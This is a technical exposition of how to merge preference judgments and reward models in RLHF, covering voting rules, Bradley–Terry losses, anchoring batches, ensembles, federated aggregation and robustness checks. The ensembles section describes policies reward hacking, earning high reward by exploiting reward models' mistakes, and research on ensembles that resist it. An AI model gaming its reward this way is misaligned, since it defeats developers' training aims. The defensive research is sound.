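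Majority labels lose information even when there are only two responses. Fitting to a 3–2 vote gives a reward gap of ln(3/2), or about 0.41, while fitting to the majority label alone gives an infinite gap. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of binary labels in general, which exclude ties and discard finer distinctions between responses.

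For merging, the timing of the majority vote matters most. Suppose three vendors each ask five annotators to compare A with B.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Vendor 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Vendor 3 | 0 | 5 | B |
| Pooled | 6 | 9 | B |

If each vendor sends only its majority label, A wins 2–1, and a model trained on the three labels gives A a reward 0.69 higher than B's. A model trained on all 15 individual votes gives B a reward 0.41 higher than A's. Projects that want majority labels should therefore add up the votes from all vendors before taking the majority.

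Even then, agreement between batches guarantees less than it does when the model trains on every vote. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven responses, one batch of five annotators and another of three. A beats five rivals and B beats four in the first batch, while A beats six and B beats five in the second. A therefore comes first and B second in both batches, and the full rankings are identical if ties are broken alphabetically. When the batches are pooled, however, B beats every rival 5–3, including A, and comes first.

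If the model trains on every vote instead, A stays ahead of B in the pool, with 33 wins to 30. Both results are defensible and reflect the earlier conflict between reinforcement and electing Condorcet winners. A project that chooses between votes and labels is therefore also choosing which of those two properties to favor.

### Building other voting rules into the loss

A project can also keep every vote and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For Bradley–Terry, the loss is the negative log-likelihood. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses meant to reproduce Kemeny's and Copeland's rules. In these losses, Δ is the first response's reward minus the second's, *y* is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and −1 otherwise, and τ, β and λ are adjustable positive constants.

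| Loss | Contribution of one judgment |
|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | ln(1 + e^(−yΔ/τ)) |
| Soft Kemeny | σ(−yΔ/τ) |
| Soft Copeland | −y · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + λΔ²/2 |

All three are sums over individual judgments, so their totals and gradients can be added across batches, as with the log-likelihood. For a fixed set of responses, win counts for each pair are enough to compute any of them.

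The Soft Kemeny loss is close to 0 when the model's scores clearly match a judgment and close to 1 when they clearly contradict it. As τ shrinks, the total loss approaches the number of judgments that the model's ranking contradicts, the same number that Kemeny's rule minimises. On the 15 pooled ballots from the previous section, a model fitted with the logistic loss ranks A first, as Borda does. With a small enough τ, the Soft Kemeny loss is lowest for the Kemeny ranking, B, A, C.

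The Soft Kemeny loss is harder to minimize than the logistic loss. Its gradient almost disappears when the model is confidently right, which An and colleagues present as an advantage, but by the same formula it also almost disappears when the model is confidently wrong. With τ = 1 and a gap of 5 in the wrong direction, the gradient is 0.007, compared with 0.993 for the logistic loss. Training can therefore get stuck at a poor ranking even though the batches' gradients add up exactly.

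Ge and colleagues prove that Kemeny's rule can reverse a unanimous preference when it is limited to rankings that a linear reward model can produce. *Differential Voting* nonetheless lists this version of the rule as Pareto optimal.

A more basic problem with the Soft Copeland loss is that it adds up individual votes, so it can't ignore the size of each majority as Copeland's rule does. A 5–0 pair contributes a net five votes and a 3–2 pair only one. As β grows, the first part of the loss approaches −1 for each judgment the model agrees with and +1 for each one it contradicts. Minimising that total is the same as minimising the number of contradictions, so in this limit Soft Copeland also becomes Kemeny.

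The second batch in the 15-ballot example is a majority cycle. Each option has one head-to-head win, so Copeland ties all three, but the sharpened Soft Copeland loss is lowest for the Kemeny ranking, A, C, B.

The theorems in *Differential Voting* don't rule this out. One shows that the loss matches the direction of the majority for a single pair considered alone. Another shows that a smoothed Copeland score approaches a count of wins, but the model's rewards determine those wins rather than the annotators' votes.

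The experiments use synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate reward for each. An and colleagues report that Soft Copeland finds the Copeland winner when there is a stable majority structure. But Copeland and Kemeny both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so success in those cases doesn't show which rule the loss follows. The logistic loss did badly in every setting, even when preferences came from consistent underlying utilities. This is surprising because Borda and Kemeny should give the same order if win rates rise with the difference in utility. Sampling noise or incomplete training may explain part of the result.

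The majority-label loss that Xiao and colleagues use follows Copeland, but it isn't a sum over judgments. Its term for a pair depends on which response won the pooled vote, and no single batch may show this. For a fixed set of responses, we can add each pair's margins across batches, record which response won, and fit the model once. With a neural network, organisations need to share votes only for pairs that more than one of them judged. They can then compute gradients separately, provided that only one of them counts each shared pair.

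### Linking batches that share no responses

Adding log-likelihoods always gives the correct pooled objective, but it may not have a unique solution. Suppose one batch compares A with B and another compares C with D. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the predictions, and here adding it only to the rewards of A and B doesn't either. We therefore can't determine from the data whether A is better than C, however many judgments each batch contains.

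Statisticians represent the data as a comparison graph, as in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021). Each response is a point, and a line joins two responses if anyone has compared them. If the graph falls into separate pieces, the rewards in each piece have their own arbitrary zero.

Finite rewards require more than a connected graph. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) cites Ford's 1957 condition: however we divide the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Two batches with no shared responses fail this condition because neither has any wins over the other.

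The simplest remedy is an anchor, a response that appears in both batches. Suppose A beats the anchor in 70 of 100 comparisons in the first batch, and C beats it in 60 of 100 in the second. A's reward is then ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 above the anchor's, and C's is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 above it. The difference is 0.44, so the model predicts that A would beat C about 61% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

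This estimate has a standard error of about 0.30, while 200 direct comparisons of A with C would give one of about 0.14. Hays and colleagues report that Arena's top model beat the 20th-ranked one 58% of the time, which is a gap of only 0.32. With 100 comparisons on each side of a single anchor, we could barely distinguish those two models.

An anchor should win some comparisons and lose others. If every response in a batch beats it every time, the reward gap between the anchor and that batch has no finite estimate. It also helps to have more than one anchor. With two, each batch gives a separate estimate of the gap between them, and a clear difference between the estimates suggests that the annotators, the instructions or the rating habits have changed. With only one, such a change would go unnoticed and affect every comparison between the batches.

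Shared features can link batches that have no responses in common. A linear reward model uses the same weights everywhere, so if the first batch shows how much annotators value brevity and the second shows how much they value politeness, the model can compare a brief response from one with a polite response from the other. But a feature links the batches only if it varies within at least one of them. If every response in the first batch is in English and every response in the second is in French, language cancels out of every comparison. The penalty or the starting values then determine the weight on language, because the data contains no information about it. A neural network has the same problem, but it is harder to notice because the network still returns a reward for both languages.

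In many RLHF datasets, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the data consists almost entirely of separate pieces. This is usually harmless, because training the language model mostly depends on which response to a given prompt is better. It becomes a problem when batches contain different responses to the same prompt, for example when a new version of the chatbot wrote the second set. Including a few of the old version's responses in the new comparisons would provide the anchors.

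## Combining reward models that are already trained

Sometimes only the finished reward model is available, because the comparisons behind it are private or lost. We can still combine such models, either through the scores they give to the same response or through their parameters. Neither method reproduces pooled training in general. In the earlier example, where A won 98, 20 and 20 of 100 comparisons in three batches, averaging the rewards reversed the pooled order. A separate question is whether the combined results can themselves be merged. If one organisation combines its three models and another combines its six, do the two combined scores determine the score that all nine models would give together?

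### Putting the scores on a common footing

When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary additive constant. One model's rewards can therefore be 3 higher than another's for every response to one prompt and 8 lower for every response to the next, even though both models predict the same preferences.

Adding a constant to all of one model's rewards doesn't change which response has the higher mean reward, but it can change which has the higher minimum. Suppose model 1 gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 0, and model 2 gives them 0 and 1. The mean is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and the difference is still 0.5 if we add 10 to both of model 2's rewards. The minimum is originally 0 for both responses. If we add 10 to model 2's rewards, model 1's rewards are lower for both responses, so the minimum equals model 1's reward and is higher for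 A. If we add 10 to model 1's rewards instead, the minimum equals model 2's reward and is higher for B.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the rewards towards being centred on zero. If a model is already trained, we can centre its rewards by subtracting their average over a set of responses to the same prompt.

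That set should stay fixed. If we centre the two models above on A and B, model 1's rewards become 1 and −1, model 2's become −0.5 and 0.5, and the minimum picks A. Now add a response C, to which model 1 gives −5 and model 2 gives 2. Centred on all three responses, the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 1 and −4 from model 1 and −1, 0 and 1 from model 2. The minimum now picks B, although the original rewards for A and B are the same as before. (Models trained to rate single responses, for toxicity or factual accuracy for example, have no free constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues combine them without adjustment.)

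The scale is harder to settle, because a wide reward gap can reflect either consistent annotators or technical settings.

| What to do with the scale | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| Leave it alone | A gap of 1 means the same in every model |
| Multiply each model's rewards by one number, so that its predicted win rates fit some held-out comparisons | Strong agreement among a model's annotators should count for more |
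| Divide by the standard deviation over a shared set of responses | Every model's annotators care equally about the differences |
| Stretch each model's rewards to run from 0 to 1 | The same, and the two most extreme rewards are reliable |
| Replace rewards with ranks | Only the order matters |

Suppose one model gives A a reward 0.1 higher than B's, which predicts that A wins 52.5% of the time, and another gives B a reward 2 higher than A's, which predicts that B wins 88% of the time. The mean of the raw rewards favors B. If the first model's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second's have one of 2, dividing each model's rewards by their standard deviation turns the gaps into 1 and −1, and the mean is a tie. Both answers are reasonable, because the raw mean gives more weight to annotators with stronger preferences and the rescaled mean gives both models equal influence.

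### Which combined scores merge

Suppose three organisations each have three reward models, already on a common scale. For one response, the scores are {1, 9, 9}, {1, 9, 9} and {1, 1, 1}.

| Rule | Result for each organisation | Merging the three results | All nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.33, 6.33, 1 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Minimum | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 9, 9, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.78, −0.78, 1 | −0.19 (their average) | −3.35 |
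| Median | 9, 9, 1 | 9 | 1 |

The mean can be merged if each organisation also reports how many models it has. The minimum and maximum can be merged without that count, since the lowest of the organisations' lowest scores is the lowest overall, and likewise for the highest. The minimum is also a veto, like the rules in Chambers's theorem, so one broken model can decide the result.

The rule with a variance penalty gives lower scores to responses on which the models disagree. Averaging the three penalised scores goes wrong because each one reflects only the disagreement inside its own organisation. The third organisation's models all give 1 while most of the others give 9, and that disagreement disappears. To merge correctly, each organisation should send the number of models *n*, the sum of their scores *S* and the sum of the squared scores *Q*. All three add, and the pooled score is

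$$\frac{S}{n} - \lambda\left(\frac{Q}{n} - \left(\frac{S}{n}\right)^2\right)$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Here the totals are 9, 41 and 329, so the mean is 4.56, the variance is 15.80, and with λ = ½ the score is −3.35.

The pooled median cannot be calculated from the organisations' separate medians, just as it could not be for annotators' scores. If the third organisation's scores were {1, 1, 9}, all three medians would stay the same but the pooled median would change to 9. Organisations that want the pooled median therefore have to share all their scores, or at least how many fall in each narrow interval, which gives the median to within the width of one interval.

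Majority vote fails on the same numbers, as it did for the three vendors. If a 9 counts as a vote for this response over a rival and a 1 counts as a vote against it, the response wins in two of the three organisations but loses the pooled vote 5–4.

### Adding rewards multiplies policies

When developers train a language model (the policy, in this context) on a combined reward, they also keep it close to its starting point π₀. For each prompt *x*, the usual objective is to maximise

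$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. π_r is the best policy because the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π_r. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change π_r, because Z(x) cancels it.

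Since exponentials turn sums into products, adding two rewards multiplies their policies:

$$\pi_{r_1+r_2} \propto \frac{\pi_{r_1}\,\pi_{r_2}}{\pi_0} \qquad\qquad \pi_{(r_1+r_2)/2} \propto \sqrt{\pi_{r_1}\,\pi_{r_2}}$$

We must divide by π₀ on the left because both policies contain it. We can therefore merge two organisations' policies without seeing either reward model, if both organisations used the same starting model and β.

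Suppose π₀ gives A, B and C equal probability. One organisation's policy picks them 80%, 19% and 1% of the time, and the other's picks them 1%, 19% and 80% of the time.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the two policies at random | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Average the rewards | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Add the rewards | 15% | 69% | 15% |

Averaging or adding the rewards favours B, which neither policy makes very unlikely. Adding gives a more extreme policy than averaging, so a project that adds rewards should raise β in proportion to the number of reward models.

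With real language models, this identity is mostly useful for understanding what a combined reward does. We can't compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response, but we can apply the formula to a short list of candidates. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each successive word is easy, but it generally gives a different policy from the formula's. Real training also only approaches the best policy.

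### Ensembles that differ by random seed

Most experiments on reward model ensembles combined several models trained on the same data, rather than models from different organisations. Their aim was to make it harder for a policy to earn high rewards by exploiting a model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human annotators to label pairs of responses. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same 46,000 prompts. These models differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the reward. To combine the five models' scores, they compared the mean, the minimum and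 the mean minus a variance penalty.

They first tested best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and returns the one with the highest reward. With reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles achieved higher final scores from the large model than single reward models did, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean eventually led to worse responses as *n* grew, but taking the minimum or the penalised mean did not.

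Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was therefore finding responses that some of the models overrated.

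Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using mostly human preference data. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

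The team then built ensembles of five reward models. When they took the mean of the five scores on the summaries, best-of-*n* responses beat the starting model's 90% of the time if the five models differed in pretraining, and 87.3% if they differed only in fine-tuning. With a single reward model, the figure was 85.3%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the responses, so these figures may be too high. The choice of combining rule made little difference, though the mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse. Coste and colleagues got different results, perhaps because they added artificial noise to their labels.

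The ensembles still failed whenever all five models made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, except those from models trained for factual accuracy, which became shorter and left out numbers. No rule in the table above can fix this, because if all five scores are too high, so are their mean, median and minimum.

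### From averaged scores to averaged weights

Running an ensemble of five large models takes five times as much computation as running one, so later work looked for versions that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three output layers, called heads, that each return a reward. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and a 6.7-billion-parameter one in place of human judges, the paper reports that three heads largely prevented the decline seen with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises research that found ensembles of LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

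One can also average the models' weights and run only the resulting model. Eisenstein and colleagues cite *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) for this approach. With linear heads on a shared network, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the scores, because each reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

This no longer holds for whole networks. Consider a tiny network that takes a number *x* and computes

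$$r(x) = v_1\max(0, w_1x) + v_2\max(0, w_2x)$$

With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the network returns *x*. Swapping the two units gives w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), and the network still returns *x*. But averaging the two sets of weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Averaging the weights of two models can therefore produce a useless model even when the two give identical outputs.

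Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are less likely to have this problem, since their units start out in the same places. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, work on weight averaging and LoRA ensembles has covered only models with shared pretraining. This restriction is inconvenient because their own best ensembles combined models with different pretraining.

Averaged weights can be merged in the narrow sense that averaging in stages gives the same network as averaging all the models at once. Two organisations can each average the weights of their own models, then average the two results, weighted by the number of models behind each. This doesn't guarantee that the resulting network performs well.

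More recent designs do not use a fixed combining rule. *UMM-RM* describes reward models with several specialised parts, or experts, and a gate that sets each expert's weight for a given prompt. It notes that such designs generally need more computation to run. They are also harder to merge, since each organisation's gate has been trained to weight only its own experts.

### When the models come from different groups

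Reward models that differ only in random seed estimate the same preferences, so their disagreement is a sign of error, and it makes sense to avoid responses they disagree about. If the models were trained on different groups of annotators, the disagreement may reflect a real difference in preferences. A variance penalty then lowers the score of every response that one group likes much more than another does, and taking the minimum reward scores each response by the group that likes it least.

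A seed ensemble can't detect disagreement among annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 40% prefer B. Five models trained on the pooled comparisons with different seeds will all give A a reward about 0.41 higher than B, and the variance between them will be close to zero.

A simple mean also favours whichever organisation trained more models. If one organisation trained five models with different seeds and another trained one, the mean of all six gives the first organisation five-sixths of the influence only because it had a larger computing budget. It is better to average over seeds within each organisation, then combine the organisations' averages using deliberately chosen weights, which the next section discusses.

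Training one model per group also has a drawback, since each model is trained on only part of the data. Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member all the data because members trained on less of it were less accurate, but groups that can't share their data can't do this.

### Combining groups' rewards in federated training

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested several ways to combine the rewards that groups compute locally. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 2,554 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, treating each country as a group. The model had to predict the distribution of a group's answers or rank the answer options by popularity. Each group scored the model's outputs with a small local model.

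The comparison covered the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule. These build on a formula from Park and colleagues (2024):

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha r_g}\right)$$

Here r_g is group *g*'s reward and *N* is the number of groups. The result approaches the minimum reward as α goes to −∞, the average as α goes to 0, and the maximum as α goes to +∞. For any fixed α, this is one of the quasi-arithmetic means from Chambers's work, so we can merge results if we know each one and the number of groups behind it.

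The adaptive rule gives each group its own α, which is larger if the group's past rewards were low. A group whose past average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. Since these weights sum to one, the exponents are small when there are many groups, and the rule behaves much like a weighted average. Each group's weight depends on every other group's history, so the rule doesn't merge in one pass.

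In the ranking task, the model earned points for each option it put in exactly the right position, with more points for higher positions. The scores run from 0 to 1. The paper calls this a Borda score, but it isn't the Borda count used in elections.

| Combining rule | Average over groups | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
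| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

According to the paper's text, the adaptive rule has the best worst-group score, 0.61, but the paper's table lists 0.61 as the rule's average score across groups. Plain averaging did slightly better than the adaptive rule for the worst-served group.

In the prediction task, the adaptive and average rules performed almost identically. When the model trained on one standard measure of distance between distributions, both rules left an average distance of 0.05 and a worst-group distance of 0.06. The results were probably so close because the adaptive rule switches to plain averaging whenever a fairness index, which is 1 when all groups get the same reward, reaches 0.9. On this measure, the index was already 0.98 before reinforcement learning began.

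*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), a larger study by the same team, raised the threshold to 0.99. It covers Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, and adds OpinionQA, a set of US surveys whose groups are demographic, such as Protestants or people who earn over $100,000. The table gives the average ranking score over groups first and the worst-served group's score second.

| Survey and model | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
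|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

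Across countries, the adaptive rule has the best scores throughout. The paper's headline figure, a 28% improvement over averaging for the worst-served group, comes from the first row. Results are mixed among the US groups, where averaging has the highest average score for Gemma, and the minimum gives the worst-served group slightly higher scores for Llama and Qwen. Gemma and Qwen scored marginally higher for their worst-served US group before reinforcement learning (0.318 and 0.239) than after training with any of the three rules.

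The prediction task shows a similar pattern. The adaptive rule scored highest across countries, averaging 0.861 for Gemma, 0.848 for Llama and 0.824 for Qwen. But for Qwen on the US surveys, it scored only 0.780, while the minimum rule scored 0.823. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the smallest model responds too weakly to the reward.

Many of these differences are a few hundredths or less, and the tables have no error bars, so the small ones may be noise. The scores also measure agreement with PluralLLM, the model that predicts each group's answers, rather than with people. If PluralLLM predicts a small group's answers poorly, a policy can score well on that group and still serve it badly.

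### Why averaged parameters can ignore a minority

When all groups use the same features and a linear reward, each group's preferences reduce to a vector of weights, and only the vector's direction affects rankings. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask how to combine these vectors so that, for example, a group with 40% of the people agrees with at least 40% of the pairwise rankings over time. They call this requirement individual proportionality.

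The ordinary average can fail a minority completely. If 60% of people have the vector (1, 0) and 40% have (−1, 0), the average is (0.2, 0). This points in the same direction as the majority's vector, so the minority disagrees with every resulting ranking.

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead. It is the direction that minimises the sum of squared angles to the groups' arrows, weighted by group size. To see what this achieves, suppose that the items' features are spread equally in all directions. Two arrows at an angle *d* then agree on a share 1 − d/180° of pairs. Put the majority's arrow at 0° and the minority's at 170°:

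| | Direction | Majority agrees | Minority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 18.6° | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 68° | 62% | 43% |

In general, the angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180° from the arrow of a group with share α, which is exactly what individual proportionality requires. The proof shows that any direction further away could be improved. Suppose the angular mean is at an angle *D* (in radians) from the group. Rotate it by 2πα directly away from the group, so that it approaches the group again from the other side. Comparing the sphere with flat geometry limits how much the squared angles to the other groups can grow, and the weighted sum changes by at most

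$$4\pi\alpha\left[(1-\alpha)\pi - D\right]$$

If *D* were greater than (1 − α)π, this would be negative, and the starting direction would not have been the minimum.

The experiments use preferences about self-driving car dilemmas (137 people), kidney allocation (404) and food donations (19), and treat each person as a group. On the original data, the choice between the ordinary average and the angular mean hardly matters, because people's arrows are similar and the two results are at most 1.2° apart. Baharav and colleagues then kept only the two features in each dataset that made people's arrows differ most. The table shows the worst-served person's agreement divided by the share that proportionality requires, so a value below 1 violates proportionality.

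| Two-feature data | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dilemmas | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

The angular mean meets its guarantee on all three, but the guarantee is weak when each person is a separate group. One person in 404 is guaranteed agreement with only 0.25% of the rankings, so a level of 3.3 means agreement with about 0.8%. Proportional Sequential Borda, which repeatedly picks the Borda winner and then reduces the weight of the people who supported it, reaches 19% on the same data. However, it needs everyone's ranking for each new set of items, so it can't be stored as a single reward model.

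The angular mean also uses only directions, so a nearly indifferent group counts as much as a passionate one of the same size. It may be the wrong choice if the size of the reward matters as well as the ranking. Baharav and colleagues cite Shirali and colleagues (2025), who argue that the ordinary average of reward functions is the principled choice in that case.

The angular mean is not composable from results. Suppose one organisation has two people with arrows at 0° and 160°, and another has two people with arrows both at 200°. Their angular means are 80° and 200°, which merge to 140°. But the angular mean of all four arrows is 230°, because the arrow at 0° is closer to 200° going the other way round. If the first organisation's arrows were both at 80°, its mean would still be 80°, but the pooled mean would be 140°. So the organisations' results and sizes can't determine the pooled direction.

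With only two features, the problem goes away if all the arrows lie within the same half-circle, because the angular mean is then just the weighted average of the angles. With three features, it can remain even when everyone broadly agrees. Take three people with arrows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). By symmetry, their angular mean is 54.7° from each arrow. If we merge the first two arrows and then add the third with the correct weights, the result is 60° from the third.

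The ordinary average is easy to merge if each organisation sends its weighted sum of vectors before rescaling it to length one. For the angular mean, organisations should send each group's vector and group size so that the server can compute the direction once from the full list. With the 24 features in the original car-dilemma data, that is 25 numbers per group.

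## Checking whether the grouping changed the answer

Many ways of merging batches are approximate, and even with an exact merge, one unusual batch can determine the winner. A team that still has its judgments, or at least its counts, can check for both problems.

### Three checks

The check that takes the least computation is to leave out one batch at a time and recompute the result. When the result is computed from counts, this takes one subtraction per batch. The table shows the results for two examples from the section on fitting one reward model. Each example has three batches of 100 comparisons between A and B, and A wins 138 of the 300 comparisons in both.

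| Left out | A's wins when the batches have 98, 20 and 20 | A's wins when the batches have 48, 46 and 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 138 of 300 | 138 of 300 |
| Batch 1 | 40 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Batch 2 | 118 of 200 | 92 of 200 |
| Batch 3 | 118 of 200 | 94 of 200 |

With similar batches, B wins whichever one we leave out. With uneven batches, A wins if we leave out batch 2 or batch 3.

A change of winner doesn't prove that the batches differ, because the top options may be almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding very small sets of votes whose removal changes a Bradley–Terry ranking. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ranking to confirm the change. Removing 0.003% of the votes,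 or one or two in a dataset of 50,000, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were more robust. These removals are worst cases, but if two votes can change the leader, losing an ordinary week's votes might too.

Repeatedly shuffling the judgments into random batches of the original sizes and recomputing the result shows how much change to expect by chance. In both examples, a random batch of 100 has 46 wins for A on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Batches with 48, 46 and 44 wins are within the range expected by chance, but batches with 98 and 20 are far outside it. Leaving out a random batch makes A the winner only about 2% of the time.

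If each annotator made many judgments, it is better to keep each person's judgments together when shuffling. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so scattering them makes the random batches too similar. If the batches cover different prompts, it is better to shuffle only within prompts that several batches judged. Otherwise, differences between prompts will look like differences between annotators.

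Shuffling the votes also tests the merging method. In the earlier example with three vendors, A won two of the three majority labels but lost the pooled vote 9–6. If we randomly divide the same 15 votes into three groups of five, A still wins two labels in 300 of 5,005 equally likely cases, or 6%. Merging labels can therefore give the wrong answer even when the vendors don't differ. In 13% of the random divisions, at least one group votes 5–0 for B, as the third vendor's annotators did, so these 15 votes can't show whether that vendor is unusual.

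The last check compares the order of each pair of responses in the batch rankings with their order in the pooled ranking. It can find changes below first place, but it also produces false alarms. Twenty responses make 190 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag nine or ten of them by chance. The number of reversed pairs is therefore more informative when compared with the number in the shuffled data.

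| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a real batch changes the winner about as often as leaving out a random one | Noise, because the top options are nearly tied |
| Merging random batches also gives a different result from pooling | The rule or merging method doesn't compose |
| Real batches differ from each other much more than random ones | The batches really differ, in their annotators, prompts, responses or instructions |
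| Every batch ranks B above A, but the pool ranks A above B | The rule can break agreement between batches, often because they made the comparisons in different proportions |

Several of these can be true at once.

### When the pooled result is the wrong target

The pooled result, which has so far been the standard for judging a merge, can also be misleading. Suppose annotators compare two response styles, A and B, with answers from the same reference model.

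| | A beats the reference | B beats the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Batch 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Pooled | 81 of 110 (74%) | 29 of 110 (26%) |

B beats the reference at a higher rate than A in each batch, but A's rate is far higher when the batches are pooled. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because the reference is much easier to beat in batch 1, which contains most of A's comparisons, while batch 2 contains most of B's. A Bradley–Terry model scores B 0.81 above A in each batch, but A 2.05 above B in the pool. Adding the two batches' counts gives exactly the same fit as pooling the data, so checking the merging arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

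Bradley–Terry therefore fails reinforcement for pairs when some comparisons are more common than others, whereas Smith's theorem guarantees this property for scoring rules. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, call the property separability and show that a wide class of similar models also lacks it.

Giving every response the same number of comparisons isn't enough to restore it. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (Csató, 2017) gives an example with four players, here called A, B, C and D. In the first half of a season, A draws with B and D, and C also draws with B and D. In the second half, A and B each lose to C and draw with D. A and B are level in each half. Over the whole season, though, B has a draw with C, the strongest player, where A has a second draw with D. A Bradley–Terry model that counts a draw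 as half a win therefore puts B ahead by about 0.18.

This seems fair, since the same result against a stronger opponent should count for more. Csató calls a version of this principle self-consistency, and proves that no ranking method can satisfy it and also preserve every agreement between two halves of a season. He also shows that a method that treats players and rounds equally can't satisfy self-consistency if it scores each round separately and then combines the scores, because an opponent's strength may only become clear in another round. Failing to preserve agreement is therefore not a reason to abandon Bradley–Terry. *Paired comparisons analysis* tested several ranking methods against a list of such properties and found Bradley–Terry among the best.

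In the example with two styles, we can repair the fit by giving the reference a separate reward in each batch. A and B keep one reward each:

$$P(i \text{ beats the reference in batch } b) = \sigma(r_i - c_b)$$

If A's reward is set to 0, the best fit gives B a reward of ln(9/4) ≈ 0.81. The reference gets a reward of −1.39 in batch 1 and 2.20 in batch 2. These rewards reproduce all four win rates exactly and predict that B would beat A 69% of the time.

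The corrected gap has a standard error of 0.77 because it depends on two sets of only ten comparisons, so the data barely favours B. The uncorrected fit puts A ahead by 2.05, with a much smaller standard error of 0.31. Ten times as much data with the same win rates would reduce the standard error of the corrected gap to 0.24.

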